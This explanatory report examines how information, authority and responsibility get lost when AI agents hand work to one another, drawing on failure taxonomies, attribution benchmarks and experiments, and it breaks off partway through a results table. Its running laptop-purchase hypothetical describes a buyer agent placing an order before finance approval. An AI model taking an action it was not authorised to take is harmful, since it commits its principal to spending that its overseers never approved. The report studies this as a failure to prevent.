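# Information loss and accountability gaps when AI agents hand work to one another

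## What passes from one AI agent to another at a handoff

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to work on a task for someone. It reads the task, calls a tool (a web search, a code editor, an ordering account), reads the result and calls the next tool, until it finishes or something stops it. Many jobs are too long or varied for one agent, so several agents share the work or take turns. A handoff is the point at which one agent stops and another continues, and the first agent usually passes the second a short written note.

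When one AI agent hands work to another, the handoff note may leave out a fact. It may also mention a condition that should have stopped an action, but only as a remark that nobody acts on. Or the new agent may take on part of the job while no one is responsible for the rest.

The sender is the agent that hands work over, and the receiver is the agent that takes it on. The handoff note is the text the sender writes for the receiver. The record is the full log of what the sender saw, wrote and did before the handoff. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

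Some systems pass on the whole record instead of relying on a thin note. Records grow quickly, however, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents during programming tasks that take a person between fifteen minutes and four hours, and gave the work to a second agent. The second agent's opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full log included, compared with about 10,000 with a written note.

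### Why agents divide work at all

The context window is one reason to divide a job among agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation page *Compaction overview* that the quality of a model's answers falls as a conversation grows, even well short of the window's limit. In its manual for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic therefore recommends giving a side task to a separate agent when the task would fill the main conversation with search results or file contents that nobody will need again.

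Speed is another reason to divide work among agents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of its research system, in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several more agents. These explore different parts of the question at the same time, each with its own context window, and condense their findings for the lead agent. Specialised agents can also have different tools and permissions, so that an agent whose job is to read files cannot delete them.

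Sometimes nobody chooses how work is divided among agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose departments each automate their own work. The personnel department's agent processes a new employee, then needs the IT agent to open accounts and the finance agent to set up payroll. The handoffs follow the existing boundaries between departments.

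OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* advises starting with one agent wherever possible, because splitting work among agents too early adds prompts, logs and points of approval without necessarily improving the result.

### An example: forty laptops

In a hypothetical purchase, an office manager asks for 40 laptops at no more than 900 euros each, or 36,000 euros in total. The laptops may come from any supplier except one that the company has barred. The finance department has not yet approved the spending.

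Four agents handle the request in turn. An intake agent reads it and writes it up. A researcher looks for suppliers and prices. A planner chooses an offer, prepares the order and asks finance for approval. A buyer, the only agent with access to the company's ordering account, places the order. The company is the principal of all four, and its purchasing manager is accountable for what they buy.

### Four forms of handoff

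The laptop chain just described is a **fixed pipeline**, in which a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance and the output of each step becomes the input of the next. Reid and colleagues call this a workflow and do not count it as an agent system in itself, since it follows a set plan. Each step may still be an agent, as here. They warn that errors cascade through a workflow in much the same way as through an agent system. Unless the programmer builds a route back, the buyer cannot ask the intake agent what it meant.

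**Delegation to a sub-agent.** The company could instead use an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. The orchestrator would ask the researcher for offers, wait for a report, and then decide what to do next. Work changes hands twice, when the orchestrator assigns it and when the sub-agent reports back, and each handoff can carry little information. A sub-agent in Claude Code works in its own context window and returns only a summary. Its built-in search agent, Explore, also starts without the file in which users keep standing instructions for a project; Anthropic leaves the file out to keep searches fast and cheap. A rule that appears only in that file reaches Explore only if the delegating agent repeats it. Sub-agents rarely see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so they are poorly placed to notice when the orchestrator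 has divided it badly.

**Takeover of interrupted work.** One agent stops partway through a task and another continues it. In the experiment by KC and Budathoki, the receiver always got the original task and the half-changed files. Some receivers got nothing else, while others also got the sender's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with set fields for details such as the changed files, the test evidence and the remaining uncertainty. From the files alone, a receiver can see that a line of code has changed, but not what the sender tested, what failed or why the line changed, so it has to find these things out again.

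OpenAI calls this kind of takeover a "handoff" in its toolkit for building agents. For example, a general agent at a customer help desk passes the conversation to a refund agent, which replies to the customer from then on. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default. A developer can add a filter that removes part of it, such as every tool call, or can require the sending agent to fill in a field, such as the reason for escalating the case. A handoff can therefore pass on everything in one system and only a single line in another.

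**Compaction.** An agent can also hand work over to itself. When its history grows too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary and the agent continues from there. In Anthropic's version, the model writes the summary, and the process can repeat if the conversation grows long again. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and they can write their own summary instructions if the default summary omits something a later turn needs. OpenAI's server can compact the history automatically once it passes a set length, but the result is encrypted, so developers can't easily check what was kept.

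Compaction can count as a handoff even though it involves no second agent. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, treats compaction, a sub-agent's report and a takeover as the same operation, because in each one an agent compresses what it has learned into a short text and the work continues from that text instead of the experience. Liu is right about the information, but compaction leaves the agent's permissions and task unchanged, while a takeover may change both.

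### Information, authority and responsibility

Hospitals hand patients from one shift to the next every day, and medicine has had to define a handover. *Safe handover*, guidance from the British Medical Association's Junior Doctors Committee, follows the National Patient Safety Agency in defining it as the transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability for some or all aspects of care" to another person or group, temporarily or permanently. The definition does not mention information, but the guidance says elsewhere that information must be passed on efficiently whenever responsibility is transferred. *Managing handovers and transitions of care*, from Britain's medical regulator, the GMC, likewise treats sharing all the relevant information as a duty that comes with transferring responsibility. On this view, the message is there to support the transfer of responsibility, so even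 an otherwise perfect message fails if the doctor receiving it does not know that the patient is now theirs.

The same distinction holds for agents. Three things can pass at a handoff:

- **Information** is what the receiver gets to know.
- **Authority** is what the receiver may do. In software this comes down to the tools, files and accounts it can use, and on what conditions.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to finish the work and to answer for the result.

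In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegation involves assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for outcomes as well as dividing up a task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a graph whose links each carry goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to another. Under this model, no agent should be able to pass on more authority than it holds.

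The three often travel together, which makes it easy to assume that they always do. They come apart readily.

Whenever a sub-agent reports back, it passes on only information. The researcher can send the orchestrator a list of prices without gaining the right to order the laptops or the duty to see them delivered. OpenAI's guide for developers describes this as using agents as tools, where the manager agent calls a specialist for a bounded piece of work and "keeps ownership of the reply". A task can also go to an agent that lacks the authority to complete it. Claude Code's Explore agent can search a whole codebase for the cause of a fault, but it has no tools for writing or editing files, so another agent has to make the repair.

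A handoff can transfer authority without transferring responsibility. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. She remains accountable for whatever the agent does with the money. The permission does not have to include what Alice wants or why, so an agent can receive authority with little other information.

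In hospitals, the dangerous case is the opposite one, in which staff take on the duty without the knowledge. The Junior Doctors Committee gives an example in which the outgoing doctors on a Saturday morning asked the day shift to take blood from a Mrs Smith, whose kidney function seemed to be getting worse. The day shift took blood but was too busy to check the results. In the evening it asked the night shift to check them, without explaining the reason for the test. The night shift found the results, which looked normal, but the blood had come from another patient called Mrs Smith on the same ward. An emergency call interrupted the Sunday handover, and the Mrs Smith who should have been tested, whose potassium had been rising all weekend, had a cardiac arrest.

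The night shift did exactly what the day shift had asked, but the day shift had not passed on its suspicion about the patient's kidneys. A doctor who knew of that suspicion might have distrusted a normal result.

Even when a profession has agreed on the definition, it can be unclear when responsibility transfers. In *Transferring responsibility and accountability in maternity care*, Chin, Warren and colleagues interviewed maternity clinicians in 2007 and found no consensus about when responsibility for a patient moves during a handover. *SHARED maternity care* describes a handover framework at an Australian private hospital as a reminder to staff that they are transferring responsibility and accountability along with information.

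"Responsibility" can mean the duty to finish a piece of work or the duty to answer for its outcome, to a customer or a court. A doctor can hold both duties at once, but an agent can probably hold only the first. A system can assign the work to an agent, which makes that agent the task owner, while a person or an organisation answers for the outcome. When the planner hands over to the buyer, the buyer becomes the task owner, but the purchasing manager still answers for the order.

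### What the laptop notes have to contain

The laptop request contains facts, binding requirements (conditions that must be met before an action is allowed), and open tasks that each need an owner.

| Item | Kind | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants 40 laptops | Fact | Intake agent, which recorded it |
| Suppliers, models and current prices | Fact | Researcher, which has to correct any errors |
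| No laptop may cost more than 900 euros | Binding requirement | Company sets it; buyer checks it before ordering |
| No order may go to the barred firm | Binding requirement | Company sets it; buyer checks it before ordering |
| No order may go out before finance approves | Binding requirement, not yet met | Finance alone can lift it; buyer checks it before ordering |
| Find suitable offers | Open task | Researcher |
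| Choose an offer and prepare the order | Open task | Planner |
| Ask finance for approval | Open task | Planner |
| Place the order | Open task, on hold | Buyer |

The missing approval appears twice, as a requirement that has to stop the buyer from ordering and as a task that has to prompt someone to request it. If only the requirement gets through the handoff, the buyer correctly waits, perhaps forever, for an approval that nobody has requested. If only the task gets through, the planner may send its request to finance while the buyer goes ahead and orders.

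The approval also sets the limits of the buyer's authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out rules for access control among agents, distinguishes several ways to restrict delegated authority. The authority can depend on a condition, expire at a set time, pass down only a fixed number of links, or require authorisation from more than one principal. The buyer's right to order combines conditions on price and supplier with a requirement that both the office manager and the finance department authorise the purchase. The company could build these limits into the ordering account, which would then refuse an early order whatever the buyer had read. If the limits exist only in a note, they can be lost like any other information.

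What passes at a handoff matters most at the last step. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on tasks whose effects are hard to undo, such as executing a financial trade or sending an email outside the company. The researcher can redo a bad search in minutes, but returning 40 laptops to a barred supplier may take weeks.

The buyer is the agent that can do the damage, and it is also the furthest from the office manager's words. When each agent reads only the note before it, the requirement for finance approval reaches the buyer through three notes. The researcher writes one of them and doesn't need the requirement to compare prices. If it leaves the requirement out as irrelevant to its own work, nothing will prompt the planner to ask about approval or the buyer to wait for it.

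## Counting and tracing failures that begin at a handoff

When a chain of agents produces a bad result, the record of the run is usually the best evidence of what happened. Researchers use these records to count failures, by labelling what went wrong in many runs, and to trace them, by working back from one bad result to the agent and step that caused it. Handoffs make both harder because the mistake is often that an agent left something out, and no single line in the record shows the omission.

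### A taxonomy of agent failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a taxonomy that much later work builds on. Six annotators, starting without a list of failure types, read about 150 records from five multi-agent systems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes until they found no new kinds of failure in further records, which took each of them over 20 hours. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

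In the first version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues report that three annotators who separately labelled the same five records initially agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.) The annotators then rewrote, split and merged the definitions, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five records. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds. So people can apply the final definitions consistently, but only after experts had argued over them at length. A team that labels its own agents' records with a home-made list should probably expect agreement closer to the first round's.

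The final dataset has 1,642 records, too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's model o1 labelled them using the definitions and some worked examples. Its kappa against the human annotators was 0.77. The humans had not found about one in six of the failures it reported, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures they had found.

Five of the 14 modes bear directly on handoffs:

| Failure mode | Definition | Share of all labels |
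|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead without asking | 6.8% |
| Lost history | Recent history drops out, and the agent continues from an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| Withheld information | An agent has information that another agent needs and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |

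In the laptop purchase, a researcher withholds information if it leaves out the need for finance approval. A planner ignores input if it reads about the approval but never requests it. A buyer fails to ask if its note doesn't mention approval and it orders anyway.

Real records are rarely so clear-cut. In one, a supervisor agent had to log in to a phone service. The agent in charge of the service never told it what format the username needed, the supervisor never asked, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues use this as their example of withheld information, but it fits failure to ask just as well. They acknowledge that these causes are hard to tell apart. When a fact is missing, the sender may have withheld it, the receiver may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped it from the receiver's context.

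### What the shares mean

In March 2025, the first version of the paper put inter-agent misalignment at 31.4% of the failures in 151 records. An intermediate version, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, put it at 36.9% over more than 200 records. In the final version, the six modes in the category add up to about 32.3%. (Lost history is not among them, because the taxonomy counts it as a system design issue.)

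The 14 shares add up to 100%, so each is a fraction of the labelled failures, not the chance that a handoff fails. If ten failures occur over a thousand handoffs and three are misalignments, misalignment has a share of 30% but affects at most 0.3% of the handoffs. Calculating a rate would also require counting the handoffs that went well, which Cemri and colleagues did not set out to do.

The category also covers much more than handoffs. Its largest mode, at 13.2% of all labels, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own next action, which can happen without a second agent. The five modes in the table add up to less than 15%, and some of those failures happen mid-conversation between agents that keep working together. But an agent that breaks a rule it never received may well get the label "disobey task specification", which belongs to a different category and accounts for another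 11.8% of labels. The share of failures that begin at a handoff could therefore be lower or higher than 15%, and the published labels aren't enough to determine which.

Cemri and colleagues suspect that agents misalign because they misjudge what other agents need to know. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched the records for such cases. They first set aside 258 records from AG2, a toolkit for building agents, because the "other agent" in them was a program that only ran code. They then examined 242 records labelled as misalignment and kept a record only if one agent had acted without taking account of another's role, knowledge or intentions, if the record showed what it should have done instead, and if they could turn the case into a clear question. Only 39 passed. That count can't be used to estimate how common such misjudgements are, because the criteria were strict and 217 of the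 242 records came from a single system, but it does show that the label covers much else.

AG2 also affects the overall figures because it supplied 597 of the 1,642 records, more than a third, mostly from solving mathematics problems. Systems fail in different ways. MetaGPT arranges its agents like an assembly line, while ChatDev imitates the phases of a software company. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but about one and a half times as many verification failures. A dataset with fewer mathematics problems and more office work would have produced different shares of each type of failure.

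The agents also ran on old models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a few open models), all released between 2023 and early 2025. In every system in the dataset, the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy for agents that work for different principals.

### Following one field name through a handoff

Applying a label such as "withheld information" requires judging what information the sender had and what the receiver needed. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where both could be checked by searching the text. In the benchmark, a model must build a working agent for a business, such as one that reviews contracts for breaches of company policy. In the paper's own setup, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a coding sub-agent.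 Each call starts a new conversation, so the sub-agent receives only what the orchestrator writes in two free-text fields, plus access to files left over from earlier calls.

According to the orchestrator's own instructions, documents will arrive in a field called "file_data", and the finished program has to read a field with exactly that name. If the program never mentions the field, the orchestrator may never have obtained the name, it may have passed the name on and the sub-agent still made a mistake, or it may have had the name but left it out of all its messages. Only the last case counts as a handoff loss.

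In one build of the contract reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 as orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent then wrote a program that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64" but never opened the contracts. That build scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build of the same task, the orchestrator told the sub-agent to decode the "file data", and the score was 0.50.

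Srivastava and colleagues found a handoff loss in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). All 29 were in the three of seven tasks that involve attached documents, where the rate was 23% (29 of 126). Contract review accounted for 24 of the losses, and its specification has no section on the interface. The specification for a task about customer calls gives the field name, and that task had one loss.

This is a rate per build, unlike the shares in the taxonomy, and it is a lower bound. If the orchestrator mentioned the field name only after the sub-agent had written the program, the audit counted the failure as a programming error. More importantly, the audit can only trace literal names. The orchestrator may also leave out a business rule or an answer from the customer, and no text search will reliably find those omissions.

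On contract review, the builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. Not all of that gap comes from the lost name, because weaker models lost it more often and would presumably have built worse agents anyway. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 18 each. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it. The same check on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where one agent both reads the specification and writes the program, found no build by Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 that failed to read attachments.

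The strongest models therefore seem to have stopped losing this kind of fact. But it is about the easiest kind to keep, because it is a short, exact string in the orchestrator's own instructions and any programmer would expect to need it. We can't infer from this result whether Opus 5 would also pass on a customer's offhand remark about which contracts are urgent.

### Five places where information drops out

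Information can also disappear before any agent has had the chance to write it into a note. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems from recordings of what the operating system did. The agent splits each investigation among several workers, and a final stage reads their findings and writes the verdict. Between a tool's output and the next run, the information crosses five boundaries:

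1. **From the tool to the model.** The harness, which is the program that wraps the model, shortened long tool results before the model read them.
2. **From reading to acting.** Each worker had a limited number of steps. In a campaign with 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly the limit.
3. **From acting to remembering.** The harness drops older turns once the history grows too long. A more generous limit kept more of them, but in one comparison it raised consumption from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes).
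4. **From the worker to the final stage.** Workers could choose whether to report. In the same campaign, 98 of the 554 passed on nothing at all.
5. **From one run to the next.** Sehgal and colleagues switched this off so that the runs would stay independent.

The fourth boundary is a handoff in the ordinary sense. The final stage can't distinguish a worker that looked and found nothing from one that found something and didn't report it, so it treats both as a clean result.

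The best measurements concern the first boundary. Over 720 runs, the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, at a fixed length, which removed whatever was near the end. One list reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. The largest prompt in any run filled less than 6% of the context window, so a larger window would not have reduced the loss.

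The agent's mistakes lined up with the losses. It named the right culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 runs when the evidence for a fault was in the list that survived, but in only 0 to 24 when the evidence was in the list that was usually lost. Sehgal and colleagues then tested whether the harness was to blame. They repaired it, put the cut back on purpose, and changed nothing else. In one version they also reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut would delete the list containing the culprit, and predicted that accuracy would fall.

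With the cut, the agent still named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with the repaired harness, because it found the same process by another route. It needed a median of 76 tool calls instead of 53. The cut may cause wrong verdicts where there is no second route. On a recording from a large real deployment, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut, which fits this possibility, though the sample is very small. The experiment's reported results cover only the shortened tool results, so it remains unknown how many wrong verdicts came from the 98 workers that handed on nothing.

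These losses are also hard to find afterwards. Many logs store the text that the harness delivered to the model, so they also lack anything the harness cut beforehand. Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because their transcripts kept both the full results and the shortened ones.

### Errors in runs that succeed

The agent that recovered from the cut shows why finding an error in a record doesn't explain a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger numbers from debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The method of labelling records is similar, although a debate isn't a handoff, since every agent keeps working on the whole question.

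Their collection is newer and about twice as large as that of Cemri and colleagues, with 3,211 failed debates. In nearly 95% of these, the agents failed to correct an earlier mistake, and in 83% there was a problem in how the group settled on an answer. One debate can have several labels, so these percentages of debates can't be compared with percentages of labels.

Pitre and colleagues then labelled 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates, and errors in the use of tools or evidence were also about equally common in both groups. Finding a reasoning error in a failed debate therefore does not show that the error caused the failure.

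Other errors were more common in the failed debates. Agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones, and failures to recover appeared in 94%, compared with 37%. The recovery label partly restates the outcome, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from something. Pitre and colleagues advise treating the labels as evidence for debugging and not as single causes.

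A handoff note that leaves out information is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the omission caused a failure. Suppose the company finds in its past laptop orders that the researcher usually leaves out the approval requirement, and that the planner usually asks finance anyway because it always does so for large sums. The omission is then a real error, but a poor explanation for the one order that went wrong. The company could show this by comparing the notes from good and bad orders, or by restoring the missing line and running the bad order again.

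### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying from the record which agent and which step caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition. The record is a sequence of steps, each the output of one agent, and an annotator marks the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. An attribution method tries to predict this step from the record. Step accuracy is the share of records in which the predicted step is the marked step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the predicted step belongs to the same agent as the marked step.

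High agent accuracy is easier to achieve. If an orchestrator writes half the steps in a record, a method that attributes every failure to the orchestrator will often be right. That is little help to a developer who needs to know which of the orchestrator's thirty messages to fix.

Zhang and colleagues started this line of work in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and the decisive step marked by hand. Because marking by hand is slow, later researchers have mostly created failures deliberately. For Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with much more reliable labels, because they know that the marked step caused the failure.

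Progress since then has been uneven. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, on both parts of Who&When, but finds that every method identifies the step much less accurately than the agent. According to *CoLFA* (2026), methods that read the whole record in one pass need little computation but do poorly on long, cluttered records, while methods that examine suspicious steps one after another need more computation for a fairly small gain.

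Some high scores may also overstate how well a method finds failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined judges, which are models that read a record and name the step at fault. On Who&When Pro, judges trained on the benchmark's own labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They had learned to look for the place where one agent's written reasoning stops, which revealed the inserted error. Adding some relevant reasoning after that place lowered the judges' scores by up to 99 points. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the failures that agents had produced by themselves. A method that never compares two turns can't detect that one note dropped something the previous note contained, so its success on inserted errors is poor evidence that high scorers can find handoff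 losses.

Human annotators also have trouble when records are long. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the decisive step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service tasks, with about 29 steps per run, and 0.67 on programming tasks, with about 120.

### Why a failure shows up late

An agent's mistake often does no visible harm until another agent acts on it. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in a different set of 578 failed attempts at questions that need several pieces of evidence, the decisive error came on average at about the sixth of thirteen turns, and the agents then spent about half the run building on it.

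The laptop purchase shows how this happens at a handoff:

1. The intake agent writes down the request with all its conditions.
2. The researcher lists three good offers and leaves out the need for finance approval.
3. The planner chooses an offer and prepares the order without asking finance.
4. The buyer places the order.
5. Finance refuses to pay the invoice.

The requirement disappeared at step 2, the buyer took the forbidden action at step 4, and the failure became visible at step 5. Most people who skim the record would probably blame the buyer, even though it followed the note it was given. The researcher's note looks fine by itself because the prices are correct and under 900 euros, and the barred supplier isn't on the list. Only someone who compares it with the intake agent's note will notice that the requirement is missing.

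Srivastava and colleagues' contract reviewer failed in the same way. The orchestrator's vague sentence about the input caused the fault, although the coding sub-agent had written every line of the faulty program.

One way to check a suspected cause is to change that step and run the rest again. *AgenTracer* (2025) builds training data this way, correcting steps in failed runs to find the decisive one. *Dittany* (2026) describes a similar method called DoVer, which intervenes at the suspected point and re-runs the system. This is far better evidence than a judge's opinion. It requires a safe copy of the environment, because a re-run could repeat real actions, such as ordering another 40 laptops. It also takes several attempts, because a model given the same input twice may behave differently.

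Even a perfect re-run can leave more than one candidate. If the researcher had kept the requirement in its note, the planner would probably have asked finance. If the buyer had asked whether finance had approved, it would have held the order. Either change would have prevented the failure. The definition selects the researcher because its error came first, but that rule is only a reasonable convention. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

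The first error in a record isn't always the cause of the failure either. If the researcher had also misquoted a price and the planner had corrected it, that mistake would not have affected the outcome. The annotators for TRAJDEBUG therefore had to separate mistakes that agents later corrected from the one that made the run fail. Some causes are not steps in the record at all, such as the programmer's decision to show each agent only the previous agent's note. If every agent had received the original request, the researcher's omission would have done no harm, but a method that can only output a step number cannot identify that decision as the cause.

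Finally, tracing a failure depends heavily on what the record contains. Who&When provides what each agent wrote. TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, also provides each agent's input at every step, although *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* discards these inputs so that the runs have the same form as those in Who&When. The inputs matter most for tracing a failure at a handoff. If the planner's output doesn't mention finance, either the requirement never reached the planner or the planner read it and didn't act on it. The developer has to fix the researcher's note in the first case and the planner in the second, and can tell which only from the text the planner received.

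## What is lost when summaries are written from summaries

In the laptop purchase, the researcher read that finance had to approve the order but didn't pass this on. This is an **omission**, which means the sender has a fact but leaves it out of the note.

The researcher could instead have changed "finance has to approve" to "finance knows about the order", and the planner would have seen no reason to ask. This is a **distortion**, where the note includes the fact but changes its meaning.

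A **failure to discover** happens when no agent has worked out a fact, so none can write it down. Suppose a supplier charges more per laptop for orders of more than 30. The researcher asks for a quote for 10 laptops and records only the price, 880 euros each. The planner asks the same supplier about 40 laptops, is quoted 910 euros each and concludes that prices have gone up. Anyone who saw both quotes with their quantities might have guessed that two orders of 20 would avoid the higher price. But the researcher had no reason to record the quantity, because nobody can tell from a single quote that it affects the price.

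These failures need different remedies. A form with a field for approvals may prevent the omission, and comparing the note with the original request may reveal the distortion, but neither helps with the supplier's pricing. On real tasks, it is also hard to tell an omission from a failure to discover because, as Liu points out, nobody can observe what the sender had understood.

### The limit on a chain of notes

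A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, puts a ceiling on what a chain of notes can carry. Suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and that Z depends on X only through Y. In the purchase, X could be the office manager's conditions, Y the intake agent's note, and Z a note that the researcher writes from Y alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, the researcher's note can't contain more information about the office manager's conditions than the intake agent's note did. If the planner then writes a note from the researcher's note alone, its ceiling is the same or lower.

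The difference between the two sides equals I(X;Y|Z), which is how much Y would still reveal about X to someone who had already read Z. It is zero if Z copies Y word for word or drops only details that have no bearing on X. So the inequality rules out a gain, but it doesn't show how much a chain loses, if anything, or whether the loss matters. Whether finance has to approve and whether the office manager prefers black laptops to grey ones are both yes-or-no facts, each carrying at most one bit, but only losing the first can lead to a forbidden order.

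The inequality is also about the information in a text, not how well a model can use it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses it to argue that one agent with the full context must do at least as well as agents that pass on messages derived from that context. This is true of an ideal reader, who can ignore surplus text. Real models often do worse as their context fills up, so *PACE* (2026) limits the argument to cases where both systems have the same reasoning budget and the single agent's reasoning doesn't degrade over long contexts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates the effect of summarizing from that of context length. It measures how much worse an agent does with a summary than with the full history, then adds the performance lost to the full history's length to get the total loss caused by the summary.

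A later writer can recover information that an earlier note omitted by reading the original record. If the planner can see the office manager's request, it can include details that the researcher left out. The theorem still holds, but the limit is now the information in the record rather than in the researcher's note. Agents can also add information by making new observations. For example, an agent that asks a supplier for a new quote may learn something that no earlier note contained.

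Reading the record also helps with facts that only several observations together can reveal. The quantity on the researcher's quote shows almost nothing by itself about how the supplier sets its prices, so leaving it out seems harmless. Together with the planner's quote, it would have revealed the pricing rule.

### Liu's worlds with hidden rules

Liu built an experiment in which the experimenter knows exactly what a good note should contain. It uses 56 small text-based worlds, each a program with hidden rules. An agent reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen, until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. Each attempt is called a life. Nobody tells the agent the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

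In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one more move in between. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, the life ends. The screen shows none of these rules, so the agent has to infer them from how the lamps react and when its lives end.

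Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives always use different versions, so a model can reuse the rules it learned in one life but not the routes. The names are made up, so a model can't recall anything relevant from its training.

The rules of the 56 worlds consist of 323 facts, five to eight per world. The designer wrote a note for each world that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Liu used to check the worlds, reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without a note and in 95.8% with the designer's note. So 300 characters are enough to convey the rules, and even this fairly weak model can act on a good note.

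Liu then compared six conditions. The first two in the table consist of single lives, and the others are sequences of eight lives.

| Condition | What the agent has while it plays | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | No note |
| Relay (R) | The previous agent's note, up to 300 characters | That note and its own life |
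| Compaction relay (C) | The previous agent's note, up to 300 characters | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay (F) | The full record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory (M) | Its own full history, as one agent playing all eight lives | No note |

The record contains each life's screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning. Sequence scores are averages over lives five to eight, when agents have had time to learn.

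The handoff loss is M − R, the amount by which one agent that remembers everything outscores a chain of agents that pass on notes. Neighbouring conditions differ in only one respect, so the loss splits exactly into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from switching to a new agent, which has read the record but did not experience the events in it. F − C is the loss from compressing the full record into 300 characters once. C − R is the further loss from compressing repeatedly, with each writer working from the previous note instead of the full record.

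### The loss in six models

All six models learned less in the chain than alone, and every 95% interval for the loss excluded zero. The table's last column gives the loss as a share of what the model gained from its own memory, (M − R)/(M − S).

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 26% |
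| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 30% |
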